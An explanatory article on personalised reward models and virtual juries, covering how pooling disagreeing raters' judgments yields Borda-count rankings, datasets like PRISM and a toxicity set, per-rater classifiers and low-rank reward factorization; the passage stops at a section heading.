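# Reward Models of Individual Raters and Groups, and the Virtual Juries Built from Them

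## Panels that disagree and what pooling their judgments loses

A reward model of an individual rater is a machine-learning model that predicts how one person would judge a piece of text, whereas an ordinary reward model predicts how people in general would judge it. Researchers have built such models for single raters and for groups, such as the raters of one country. Some designers assemble them into virtual juries, which combine the models' predicted judgments into a single decision. Anyone who builds a virtual jury has to decide whose predicted judgments count, so the subject draws on survey research and the theory of voting as well as machine learning.

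Such models are needed because of how developers gather human judgments. A company that wants software to recognize toxic comments, or a chatbot to write answers that people like, pays people to judge examples. These people are called raters (papers also call them annotators, labelers or participants), and raters who judge the same kind of question form a panel. Members of a panel often disagree. Developers usually either train on the majority vote for each example or train a single "pooled model" on everyone's answers without including who gave each one.

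Chatbot developers mostly pool their raters' judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard recipe, a rater makes a preference comparison by reading a prompt with two responses and picking the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores any response by estimating how much people will prefer it, and then adjust the chatbot until its responses score highly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind the recipe: each person has a preference, the rating task captures it, and aggregating the answers of raters who disagree recovers a true signal. Much depends on the last assumption, because raters often disagree. On well-known preference datasets they agree with each other only 63–73% of the time, according to the figures in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), while raters choosing at random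 would agree 50% of the time.

### From comparisons to scores

Nearly all reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It ties the scores of two responses, s(A) and s(B), to the chance that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)))

The predicted probability that raters prefer A depends only on the gap s(A) − s(B). A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Conversely, if raters prefer A with probability p, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)). Developers fit a reward model by searching for the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

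The formula is crude, but it predicts more mistakes when two options are close in value. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, points out that people do make more mistakes in such cases, and she thinks this probably accounts for the formula's success. Many versions add a parameter for consistency, so that a careful rater's choices follow the scores more closely than a careless rater's do.

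The standard version has one set of scores for everybody, so it can't represent differences of opinion. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists this among the method's weak points, because raters on real panels differ in expertise, attention and values, and a model that ignores these differences can produce biased scores.

### One score for a split panel

Suppose that 60% of a panel prefer response A to response B nine times in ten, and the other 40% prefer B nine times in ten. The log-odds gap between A and B is ln(0.9/0.1), or about +2.2, for the larger group and −2.2 for the smaller one. In the pooled answers, A wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 of the comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of ln(0.58/0.42), or about +0.32.

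The pooled model describes a rater who leans slightly towards A, but nobody on this panel has a gap anywhere near 0.32. A panel of raters who were all close to indifferent would have produced the same 58% and the same score, so a developer who has only the pooled scores cannot tell such a panel from a divided one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) explains that pooling turns disagreement into a smaller margin between the two responses, when it should show up as uncertainty.

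Adding a third response, C, makes the problem worse. Suppose the larger camp scores C as far below B as B is below A, and the smaller camp has the same gaps in the reverse order. In the pooled judgments, A beats B 58% of the time, and B beats C at the same rate. Score gaps in a Bradley-Terry model add up, so the gap between A and C has to be 0.64, and A should beat C 66% of the time. It actually beats C about 60% of the time. The larger camp almost always picks A over C and the smaller camp almost never does, so the pooled rate is close to the larger camp's share of the raters. No three scores fit all three percentages. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove the general result that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of raters, even when each rater follows their own Bradley-Terry model.

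### The voting rule inside pooled training

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry training on pooled judgments ranks responses by Borda count. They treat the rater's identity as "hidden context", meaning information that affects the judgments but never reaches the reward model.

Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. A response's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of responses is compared equally often, and that the model can give any response any score. In a small synthetic experiment, the learned scores agreed closely with Borda count.

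The rule counts wins and gives little weight to how much is at stake in each. Siththaranjan and his co-authors imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If a passage on the grant makes an answer 1 point less useful to 80% of customers and 10 points more useful to the other 20%, it raises average usefulness by 1.2 points. But the answer with the passage loses four out of five comparisons, so pooled training pushes the chatbot to leave the passage out.

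Borda count gives less weight to strong feelings, which limits the influence of a small faction with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues grant that catering to such a faction could be dangerous. They also prove that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility whenever raters' utilities vary around the average in the same way for every response. When the variation differs between responses, as with the Pell Grant, the two rankings can differ however much data is collected, because no method can always recover average utility from anonymous comparisons. Under Borda count, a voter can also help a favourite by dishonestly ranking its strongest rival last, and a rater who understands how the model is trained can do the same.

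Shirali and colleagues add that a response's Borda count depends on which other responses it is compared with. In one example, two equally large camps judge three responses. When the third response makes up 2% of the alternatives in the data, pooled training ranks the second response above the first. At 4% the order flips, although nobody's preferences have changed and average utility still favours the second response. In another example, one camp strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The average rater is better off with either short or long summaries than with medium ones, yet Borda count ranks medium first. Medium wins only about 50.3% of its comparisons, a margin that a real dataset could easily hide.

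They found the same thing in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. The answer that Borda count ranked first was only the second or third preference of each political group, and a modest change in how often each answer served as the alternative changed the winner. The team selected this question and estimated the group scores from the survey shares, so the result shows that the effect can occur with real opinions, but not how often it does.

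### Majority, spread and person

A model of a divided panel can be built to predict the majority answer, the spread of answers, or a particular person's answer.

Most classifiers aim to predict the majority answer, which makes them look better than they are. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced virtual juries, cites an earlier result in which a toxicity classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the labels of non-majority raters were counted too. The score is a common accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

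A model of the spread might predict that 40% of raters will call a comment toxic. This represents the panel more accurately, and some reward models similarly give each response a range of scores without using rater identities. But it does not tell a designer who disagrees. Suppose 40% of a panel would call each of two comments toxic. For the first comment, the 40% are scattered across the panel with no pattern, while for the second they are nearly all the raters who belong to the group it attacks. A moderator would have good reason to treat the two comments differently, even though the spread is identical.

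Only a model of particular people separates the two cases, because it links each predicted answer to a rater whose background and other judgments the designer can look up. The designer can also add up the individual predictions to get the spread of answers, then take the larger share as the majority answer. But the designer can't recover the spread from the majority answer, or the individual raters' answers from the spread.

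Such patterns appear in data. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), a large study of toxic comments, found that LGBTQ+ raters had 1.64 times the odds of calling a random comment toxic, other traits being equal. Raters to whom religion was very important had 1.84 times the odds of those to whom it was not important.

Individual answers are also the hardest to predict, because some of the differences between people's answers have nothing to do with their opinions. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey more than 110 works on disagreement and trace it to the text, the task design and the raters themselves. They cite a finding that raters contradict their own earlier answers about a quarter of the time. According to *PEBS* (2026), people also use a scale from 0 to 100 differently, so one rater's 70 may express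 the same opinion as another's 50, and a pooled model mixes these differences in habit with real differences in response quality.

### Three datasets and their gaps

To model individuals, researchers need data that keep a record of who said what. Three datasets carry much of the work.

For the toxicity set, Kumar and colleagues had paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". All five raters of a comment gave the same rating only 15% of the time. Gordon and colleagues, who trained their juries on this set, reduced the scale to toxic or not toxic and still found that raters disagreed 35.9% of the time. Both figures probably overstate the disagreement over everyday comments, because Kumar's team drew half of the set from the range of machine toxicity scores where pilot raters had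 agreed least.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collects ratings of chatbot responses from 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and their values. Each then held up to about six conversations with language models from a set of 21, some on any topic they liked and others on their values or something controversial, and rated the responses on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses, each linked to a profile of the person who rated it.

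Community Alignment, another chatbot dataset, has 233,319 comparisons, while PRISM has 27,172. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected it from raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of it is in languages other than English. Raters chose the best of four responses, sometimes to their own prompt and sometimes to one that other raters also judged.

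| | Toxicity set | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 17,280 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Items | 107,620 comments | 8,011 conversations | 233,319 comparisons |
| Raters per item | 5 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Judgments per rater | at least 20, rarely more | median of 19 comparisons | median of 67 comparisons |

In a table of the toxicity set with a row for each rater and a column for each comment, raters filled in roughly 538,000 of about 1.86 billion cells, or one in every 3,456. The filled cells are also clustered, because the same five people rated the same block of 20 comments. Two raters from different blocks usually have no comment in common, so a model can compare them only through their ratings of similar comments. Five raters per comment was a reasonable choice for estimating the average rating, since in a pilot with ten ratings per comment, five were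 enough to bring 78% of the comments close to their final average. A model of individuals, however, tries to recover the differences between raters that the average hides.

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so no two of them judged the same response, and an apparent difference in taste may be a difference in what they asked about. In one of the few direct tests of what pooling loses, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the participants two years later to talk to several versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. The version tuned to each participant's own ratings did only marginally better than the version tuned on everyone's ratings together. Pooling may lose less than the theory suggests, or 19 comparisons per person may be too few to learn an individual's preferences.

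None of the three is a representative sample of the people whom chatbots and filters serve. The toxicity raters all lived in the United States, but the sample does not match the census, with 40% aged 25 to 34 and only 3% aged 65 or older. PRISM includes samples of 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States that match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, with some remaining skew. Elsewhere, Kirk and colleagues balanced by gender where they could. They acknowledge that PRISM as a whole leans White, Western and educated, that all its participants speak English, and that the two census samples tilt it towards countries that AI research already favours. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues built subsets, totalling 2,215 people, that balance age, gender and ethnicity in each country. They use the word "representative" only for a separate survey, for which the polling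 firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the same five countries and also matched them on education and region.

That survey also exposed a gap in the responses that raters choose from. Zhang's team had 21 language models answer everyday prompts in English, and the values in the answers matched only 41% of the preferences that people expressed. When a model wrote four candidate responses in the usual way, 60–80% of the sets contained no response that leaned towards traditional values, or towards the concern with security that the researchers call survival values. A grieving rater who would have liked a religious reply cannot show this by choosing among four secular ones. The team then asked a model for four responses at once that "represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. Chatbots fine-tuned on such sets beat their untuned originals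 at expressing a chosen value in about 70–90% of match-ups, compared with roughly chance level for ordinary sets. GPT-4o both picked the preferred responses for training and judged the match-ups, so the experiment tests whether the comparisons capture differences in values, without the noise that human raters would add.

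## Predicting each rater's label

Because these datasets record who gave each judgment, a developer can train a classifier to predict how a particular rater would label a text nobody has rated yet. Each training example consists of a text, a rater and the label that the rater chose. Most of these classifiers begin with a text encoder that all raters share. The encoder is a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers describing its content. The older of the two main designs gives each rater a separate output on top of the encoder. The newer one gives each rater a short list of learned numbers, called a rater vector, which the model combines with the numbers for the text.

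### A separate output for each rater

Researchers long treated disagreement as error. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates one true label for each item, along with how often each rater is wrong. Xu and Jurgens trace the alternative, which treats predicting each rater's judgments as its own task, to Cohn and Specia's 2013 work on people who judge machine translations. Their statistical model included a table of how similar each pair of raters was, which controlled how much the model used one rater's judgments to predict another's. In 2018 Rodrigues and Pereira built a neural version, CrowdLayer, which adds a small layer for each rater at the end of the network. These layers account for each rater's errors, but the goal was still to predict a single correct label.

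In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) predicted each rater's label. Their main dataset, the Gab Hate Corpus, contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters labelled as hate speech or not. Each post has about three labels. The average rater gave about 4,800 labels, compared with about 20 in the toxicity set.

They built three models on BERT, an older and fairly small language model that represents a text as 768 numbers. The ensemble consists of 18 copies of BERT, each trained on only one rater's labels. The multi-label model is a single BERT with one final layer that produces 18 probabilities, one for each rater. The multi-task model also uses a single BERT but has a separate final layer for each rater. The last two models are mathematically similar, because each of the 18 outputs in the multi-label model already has its own weights. The multi-task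 model mainly doubles those weights by scoring "hate" and "not hate" separately.

With three labels per post, 15 of the 18 raters have no label for a typical post. The researchers handled the gaps by masking them, so that the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, counts only labels that exist:

loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ∈A(i) ℓ(yᵢⱼ, pⱼ(xᵢ))

Here A(i) is the set of raters who labelled post i, yᵢⱼ is rater j's label, pⱼ(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for that rater, and ℓ measures the difference between the label and the prediction. If raters 2, 7 and 11 labelled a post, the other 15 outputs are not trained on it. The shared encoder is still trained on every post, so rater 4's output benefits from posts that rater 4 did not label. The ensemble has no shared encoder, so it lacks this benefit.

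At test time each model predicts all 18 labels and takes the majority. The baseline was an ordinary BERT classifier trained on majority labels. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which balance the share of flagged posts that are hateful against the share of hateful posts that the model flags.

| Model | F1 on majority label | F1 on individual labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.3 | not tested | 20.5 minutes |
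| Ensemble | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 minutes |
| Multi-label | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 minutes |
| Multi-task | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 minutes |

The multi-task model beat the baseline by about two points at predicting the majority label, which is the task the baseline was trained for. Davani and colleagues think this is because majority labels are inconsistent. Different raters judge different posts, so the same phrase can be labeled hateful in one post and harmless in another, even if every rater is consistent. The two models disagreed on 1,945 posts, and the multi-task model matched the human majority on about two thirds of them. Most of these were posts the baseline had wrongly flagged, often ones containing a slur or the name of a social group.

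The individual scores are harder to interpret because Davani's team did not score the baseline on individual labels. A model that ignored the raters' identities might have scored close to 63.2.

Their second dataset, GoEmotions, shows what happens when some raters contribute few labels. In it, 82 raters marked the emotions in Reddit posts. Of these, 29 had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training set and six had fewer than 100. Raters also marked each emotion rarely (fear in only 1.6% of cases), so some outputs had no positive example to learn from. The multi-task model beat the baseline on two of six emotions and lost on four, although the ranges of scores over repeated runs largely overlapped. With only the 53 raters who had more than 1,000 labels, it beat the baseline on four emotions, but by less than a point each time. Scores typically moved by two to six points from run to run, so the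 result is closer to a tie.

### Predicted disagreement as a warning

The predicted labels also give an estimate of how much the raters would disagree. Davani and colleagues measured this as the variance of the predictions, which for yes-or-no labels is the share of raters predicted to say yes multiplied by the share predicted to say no. If 9 of 18 outputs predict "hate", the variance is 0.25, the highest possible value. If 16 do, it is about 0.1, and if all 18 agree, it is zero.

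The variance of the multi-task model's predictions tracked the real disagreement among raters more closely than two standard estimates of a single classifier's uncertainty did: the probability the classifier assigns to its answer, and how much the answer varies when parts of the network are switched off at random. On the Gab posts, the variance averaged 0.049 when the model's majority prediction was right and 0.170 when it was wrong, so a platform could send high-variance posts to human moderators. This would miss some errors, because a small but significant number came with nearly unanimous predictions.

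A developer can get such a warning without modeling each rater, though. When Davani's team trained an ordinary BERT model to predict the amount of disagreement directly, its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the real disagreement, about the same as the multi-task model's. The multi-task model's separate outputs are useful when the developer wants to know who disagrees.

### Where separate outputs break down

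Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023), in *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, tested the multi-task design on four other datasets. It performed worse than a BERT model with a single output on all of them. One dataset contained tweets that more than 800 crowd workers had labelled as offensive or not. Some workers labelled a single tweet and one labelled 1,988, and 91% of the workers were missing from at least one of the training, development and test sets. Vitsakis and colleagues concluded that modelling individuals was unfeasible for this dataset.

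A second failure is more surprising, because the data ought to suit a model of individuals. Three raters with distinct outlooks (a moderate woman, a liberal woman and a conservative man) each labelled all of about 940 Arabic tweets for misogyny. The multi-task model scored 0.58 on the majority label, and the single-output model scored 0.78. Vitsakis and colleagues suspect that 657 training tweets were too few, since Davani's team had tens of thousands. Both results come from a competition that scored only the majority label and the spread of labels, so they don't show how well the model predicted each rater's labels.

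Separate outputs also become unwieldy with many raters. With 768 numbers per text and two possible labels, each rater's output has 1,538 weights. The 18 Gab raters need about 28,000 weights, a tiny number compared with BERT's. The 17,280 raters in the toxicity set would need almost 27 million, and training would have to set each person's 1,538 weights from about 20 labels.

The model has no output for a rater who was not on the panel, so the developer has to collect labels from that person and train another output. Until then, the model can only predict other people's labels.

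### A vector for each rater

Gordon and colleagues built the predictor for their virtual juries on the toxicity set, so they needed a model that could learn each rater's judgments from about 20 labels. They borrowed from recommender systems, which predict, for example, how a Netflix viewer will rate a film. A recommender system typically learns a vector for each viewer and each film, and it fills in what it lacks about one viewer from others with similar tastes. Other viewers have usually rated a film already, but a new comment has no ratings, so the predictor has to work out the comment's vector from its words.

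For each prediction, the model combines vectors for the comment, the rater's groups and the rater. The comment vector comes from BERTweet, a language model pre-trained on English tweets. The group vectors represent traits that the rater declared, such as gender, race, age, education, political affiliation and the importance of religion in their life. Everyone with the same trait shares its vector, so the model can learn it from the labels of hundreds or thousands of people. Each rater's own vector consists of 32 learned numbers that capture how that person differs from their groups.

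The model joins the vectors end to end and passes them to a Deep & Cross Network, a design for recommender systems. Its cross layers multiply features together, so the effect of one feature can depend on another. Its deep part, a stack of ordinary neural-network layers, learns less regular combinations. The last layer outputs the predicted rating as a single number.

A model without interactions might just add a score for the rater to a score for the comment. Every rater would then put all comments in the same order, and strict raters would differ only in giving higher scores. A model with interactions can represent someone who doesn't mind swearing but finds insults to religion extremely toxic.

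BERT-style language models start to overfit, or memorize their training examples, after a few passes through the data, but the vectors and the Deep & Cross Network start from random numbers and need longer. Gordon's team first tuned BERTweet on another large set of toxic comments. They then trained all the parts together for two passes, froze the language model, and trained the rest for eight more. The loss was the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings.

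### How accurate the jury predictor is

Gordon and colleagues set aside 5,000 comments with 24,545 ratings for the test. The model had not been trained on these comments, but it had learned the raters' vectors from their ratings of other comments. They measured its mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Model | Information about the rater | MAE |
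|---|---|---|
| Pooled BERTweet model | none | 0.90 |
| Jury predictor without rater vectors | declared groups | 0.81 |
| Full jury predictor | declared groups and identity | 0.61 |

The group vectors account for a little under a third of the total improvement and the rater vectors for the rest. Davani's study lacked this comparison, which shows that knowing who the rater is helps a great deal.

The drop from 0.81 to 0.61 does not show what the rater vectors have captured. Kumar and colleagues had already found that a toxicity classifier became far more accurate about individuals once they shifted its score up or down by a fixed amount for each rater. Twenty ratings are enough to tell whether someone is strict or lenient, but they hold much less information about which kinds of comment that person finds worst. Some of the drop must reflect strictness, but the published figures don't show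 how much, because none of the three models compared was a pooled model with a fixed shift for each rater. How much is due to strictness matters for a virtual jury, because jurors who differ only in strictness would never disagree about which of two comments is worse.

The full predictor helped most for the groups that the pooled model predicted worst. The pooled model's MAE was 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters, which is 35% higher. The full predictor reduced these to 0.62 and 0.65. Gordon's team compared errors by group because a model that relies on similar people can erase the views of unusual ones, and members of small groups are most at risk. Error was no higher for the 424 Hispanic raters in the test than for the 9,087 White raters, with an MAE of 0.57 against 0.60. These are group averages, so the model may still predict some individual raters badly.

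Designers of a virtual jury mostly care about its verdict, which averages several predicted ratings. A small part of the toxicity set has ten ratings per comment instead of five, so Gordon and colleagues treated each group of ten raters as a jury. For 550 juries, they compared the average predicted rating with the average real rating. Their model's MAE was 0.27, and the pooled model's was 0.41.

Averaging cancels much of the error in the individual predictions. If the ten errors had been independent, averaging would have cut 0.61 to roughly 0.19, so some of the error is probably common to the whole jury, as it would be if the predictor misread the comment itself. The jury predictor was also given the identities of the ten raters, an advantage that would shrink on a larger panel. Gordon and colleagues point out that with so few raters the average depends heavily on who they are. The average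 of several hundred ratings would depend much less on any one person.

### What a rater vector fixes

A rater vector eases the shortage of labels because each person adds 32 numbers to the model instead of 1,538, and the network that interprets those numbers learns from everyone's ratings. Xu and Jurgens consider the ability to handle thousands of raters with few labels each an important advantage over separate outputs. They also describe newer designs in which a second network generates a small set of adjustments to the language model for each rater, so the developer doesn't have to store a vector for everyone.

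But a new rater still has no vector. One solution is to collect some ratings from that person and fit only the 32 new numbers, keeping the rest of the model fixed. Another is to use only the group vectors, which is equivalent to the version that scored 0.81. When someone has rated only a few comments, their vector contains little information about them, so the model has to fill in the rest from people who seem similar, and it may be wrong about that person.

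### Showing a language model the rater's past answers

Large language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Developers can use this ability, called in-context learning, as another way to represent a rater. They put some of the person's past answers in the prompt and ask the model for the next one. The most direct comparison with trained models comes from the third edition of the Learning With Disagreements competition, which Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. Teams could predict the spread of labels for each text, the label each rater gave, or both. Nine teams entered the individual-label task, which used four datasets.

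| Dataset | What the raters judged | Answer | Raters | Average training labels per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (CSC) | how sarcastic a reply is | 1 to 6 | 872 | 29 |
| Irony (MultiPICo) | whether a social media reply is ironic, in nine languages | yes or no | 506 | 120 |
| Paraphrase (Par) | how close two questions are in meaning | −5 to 5 | 4 | 400 |
| Inference (VariErrNLI) | whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | one or more of three labels | 4 | 361 |

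For irony and inference, the score was the error rate, the share of labels that a system got wrong. For sarcasm and paraphrase, it was the average distance from the rater's answer divided by the length of the scale, so a score of 0.1 on the paraphrase set means an average miss of one point. The organizers supplied two baselines, one that guessed at random and one that always gave the most common label in the training data.

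Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, describe the system that came first overall on both tasks. They started with the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open language model, and trained it on more than 40 other datasets in which people's answers vary, to make it better at learning from examples. They then trained it on the competition's own data, one rater at a time, to predict each rater's next label from the earlier ones.

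At test time, Sorensen and Choi gave the model a prompt that described the task and the rater's declared traits, listed a random selection of the rater's past answers, and ended with the new text. The prompt had room for 16 to 35 past answers on average, depending on the dataset. From the probabilities the model gave each label, they submitted the most likely label for yes-or-no questions and the median for scales, because the median has the smallest expected distance from the true answer.

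The runner-up used a simpler method. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, ten of a rater's past answers and asked it to predict the next, without training it further.

Nguyen and Thin (2025), in *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025*, took third place with a BERT model fine-tuned on a separate example for each rater's view of each text. They added background information about the rater where they had it.

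| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL (Gemma 3, trained, with examples) | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa (GPT-4o, ten examples) | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter (BERT, trained on text and rater) | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Most common label | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| Random guess | 0.352 | 0.499 | 0.367 | 0.497 |

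The best systems' lead over the baselines varies widely by dataset. On paraphrase, always predicting the most common label is off from a rater's answer by 3.6 points on average, and twinhter is off by 0.8. On sarcasm, the best system reduces the average error from about 1.2 points to 0.8. On irony, only Opt-ICL significantly beat the most common label, and its error rate was just 2.7 percentage points lower. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the large number of raters made irony hard. Across all four datasets, always predicting the most common label finished fifth of eleven entries, ahead of five teams, although some of those teams skipped datasets and received the random baseline's scores for them.

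A system can beat the most common label without learning anything about individuals, since that baseline ignores the text as well as the rater. A better test is to remove most of the system's information about each rater and see how much worse it gets. When Sorensen and Choi cut their prompts down to a single past answer, the error rose from 0.289 to 0.305 on irony and from 0.156 to 0.185 on sarcasm, which is about 0.15 of a point on the six-point scale. The error rose much more on paraphrase, from 0.119 to 0.216, or about one point on its scale. The past answers therefore help on every dataset, but only a little on the two with hundreds of raters. Removing the raters' declared traits made almost no difference.

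### Learning raters through training or through the prompt

On the paraphrase set, Sorensen and Choi's prompts included a code for each rater. During training, the model had seen each code with hundreds of that rater's answers, so it could in principle have learned to link them, but it still needed examples in the prompt. This is consistent with their light fine-tuning and doesn't show that training can't teach a model about individuals. Nguyen and Thin's model, which has no examples in its prompt, made far fewer errors than either prompted system on paraphrase and inference.

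The two datasets where training won, paraphrase and inference, have four raters each, with hundreds of labels per person. Nguyen and Thin report that their system does best when there are few raters and each provides rich information. On sarcasm, with 872 raters and 29 labels each, it was statistically tied with predicting the most common label. It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the number of labels, because the paraphrase and inference raters also wrote explanations, which all three leading systems used. The paraphrase and inference test sets are also small, with 50 texts and about 200 labels each.

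Training on the competition's data helped most on the large datasets. Without it, Opt-ICL's error rose from 0.289 to 0.316 on irony, no better than always predicting the most common label, and from 0.156 to 0.191 on sarcasm. Even a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 without this training did worse on both than the trained 12-billion-parameter model. On the two small datasets, the 12-billion-parameter model did about as well without the training as with it.

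Ignatev and colleagues chose the ten examples either for their similarity to the new text or to reflect the rater's usual mix of labels. With GPT-4o, the selection method made little difference to individual predictions. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B had error rates of 37.5% to 39.9% on irony, worse than the 31.6% from always predicting the most common label. The team attributes this to weak support for several of the nine languages. All three models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

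The models reproduced some raters' habits closely. One of the four paraphrase raters used the answer 0 much more than the others, giving it to most pairs of questions that did not contradict each other. The models learned this habit, and they never predicted 0 for two raters who rarely used it. But they often predicted unanimous agreement on texts that looked straightforward but had divided the raters. In one example, someone reminisces about the days when a few small coins would last a day, and the reply is "How old are you?" More than half of the raters found the reply ironic.

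Prompting also has practical drawbacks. At prediction time, Opt-ICL's prompts had room for only about 16 of the average irony rater's 120 training labels. Prediction is slow because the model has to read a long prompt for each label. Predicting the 18,693 labels in the irony test set took 23.5 hours on one graphics processor, though Sorensen and Choi say that they did little to optimize it.

Prompting, however, is the easiest way to add a rater. A developer can put a new person's first few answers in the prompt and make predictions immediately, without fitting an output or a vector. The competition did not test this, because every rater in its test sets had also appeared in the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues list this as a limitation, since real systems will have to handle people they have no record of.

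## Personal reward models built from shared reward functions

The classifiers in the last section predict one fixed judgment about a text, such as how toxic a particular rater would find it. Developers who tune chatbots need a score for any response to any prompt, so that software can rank replies nobody has read. A personal reward model gives these scores for one rater. It still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but with separate scores for each rater, and developers train it on preference comparisons that record who made them.

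*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes the possible gain from a personal model as a game. A player picks one of two responses, then meets a random rater and wins if that rater prefers the pick. On the split panel from the first section, a player who always picks A wins 58% of the time. A player who learns who the rater is before picking wins 90%, because each camp chooses its favourite nine times in ten. If the whole panel preferred A nine times in ten, both players would win 90%, so knowing the rater would not help. The paper shows that when raters agree like this, a personal model is often the worse choice, because it has more to learn and may need more data to reach the same error.

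Individual raters usually make too few comparisons to train a separate reward model for each of them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward model typically needs thousands of comparisons, but the median PRISM participant made 19.

### A few functions for everyone, a few weights for each rater

In March and April 2025 three teams published much the same solution. Barreto's team calls the shared parts reward features, Shenfeld's team calls the method reward factorization, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, call it low-rank reward modelling, or LoRe for short. All three learn a few base reward functions from everybody's comparisons. Each base function, V₁, V₂ and so on, scores any response to any prompt. Each rater has a weight vector w, with one number per function, and the rater's reward for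 a response is the weighted sum of its base scores:

reward = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … = w · V

Suppose there are two base functions, labeled "detail" and "warmth" for convenience. Response A scores (2, 0) and response B scores (0, 1). A rater with weights (0.8, 0.2) gives A a reward of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and B a reward of 0.2. The gap is 1.4, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that this rater prefers A with probability 0.80. A rater with weights (0.3, 0.7) gives A 0.6 and B 0.7, so the formula predicts that this rater prefers B with probability 0.52. The two raters disagree because they weight the same scores differently.

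The idea, like that of rater vectors, comes from recommender systems. Every rater's reward for every response can be arranged in a table. If a few base functions are enough, this table is the product of two much smaller ones, which hold the weights and the base scores. Such a table is called low-rank, and a method that relies on this property can estimate the whole table from a small share of its cells. No table can hold every possible chatbot reply, so Bose and colleagues compute the base scores from the text. In their experiments, a ready-made reward model turns each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, and each base function is a weighted sum of those numbers. Separate reward models of this kind would need 4,096 weights for every rater, whereas LoRe needs 4,096 for every base function and only a handful per rater.

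Training fits the base functions and all the weight vectors together, by making the recorded choices as likely as possible. In LoRe this means minimizing

Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σ log(1 + exp(−wᵢ · (V(chosen) − V(rejected))))

where the inner sum runs over rater i's nᵢ comparisons. Each term is a penalty for surprise. If the first rater in the example picks A, the term is 0.22, and if they pick B it is 1.62. Dividing by nᵢ gives every rater the same say in shaping the base functions, however many comparisons they made.

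Fitting the weights and base scores together is difficult because they are multiplied, so the best value of each depends on the other, and a search from a random start can settle on a poor solution. Shenfeld and colleagues found that results varied a lot in quality from run to run. They now start from a singular value decomposition of the table of recorded choices, a standard way to find the few patterns that best reconstruct a table, and refine from there.

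They also found that the solution is not unique. The predictions stay the same if a developer doubles every base score and halves every weight, or replaces the two functions with their sum and difference and adjusts the weights to match. The sum scores A at 2 and B at 1, and the difference scores A at 2 and B at −1. A rater with weights (0.5, 0.3) on these new functions has the same rewards as one with weights (0.8, 0.2) on the old ones. So a developer cannot tell from the data whether a function measures detail or warmth. Shenfeld's team adds a penalty on large weights, which fixes the scale and makes training stable but does not give the functions a meaning.

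### What negative weights add

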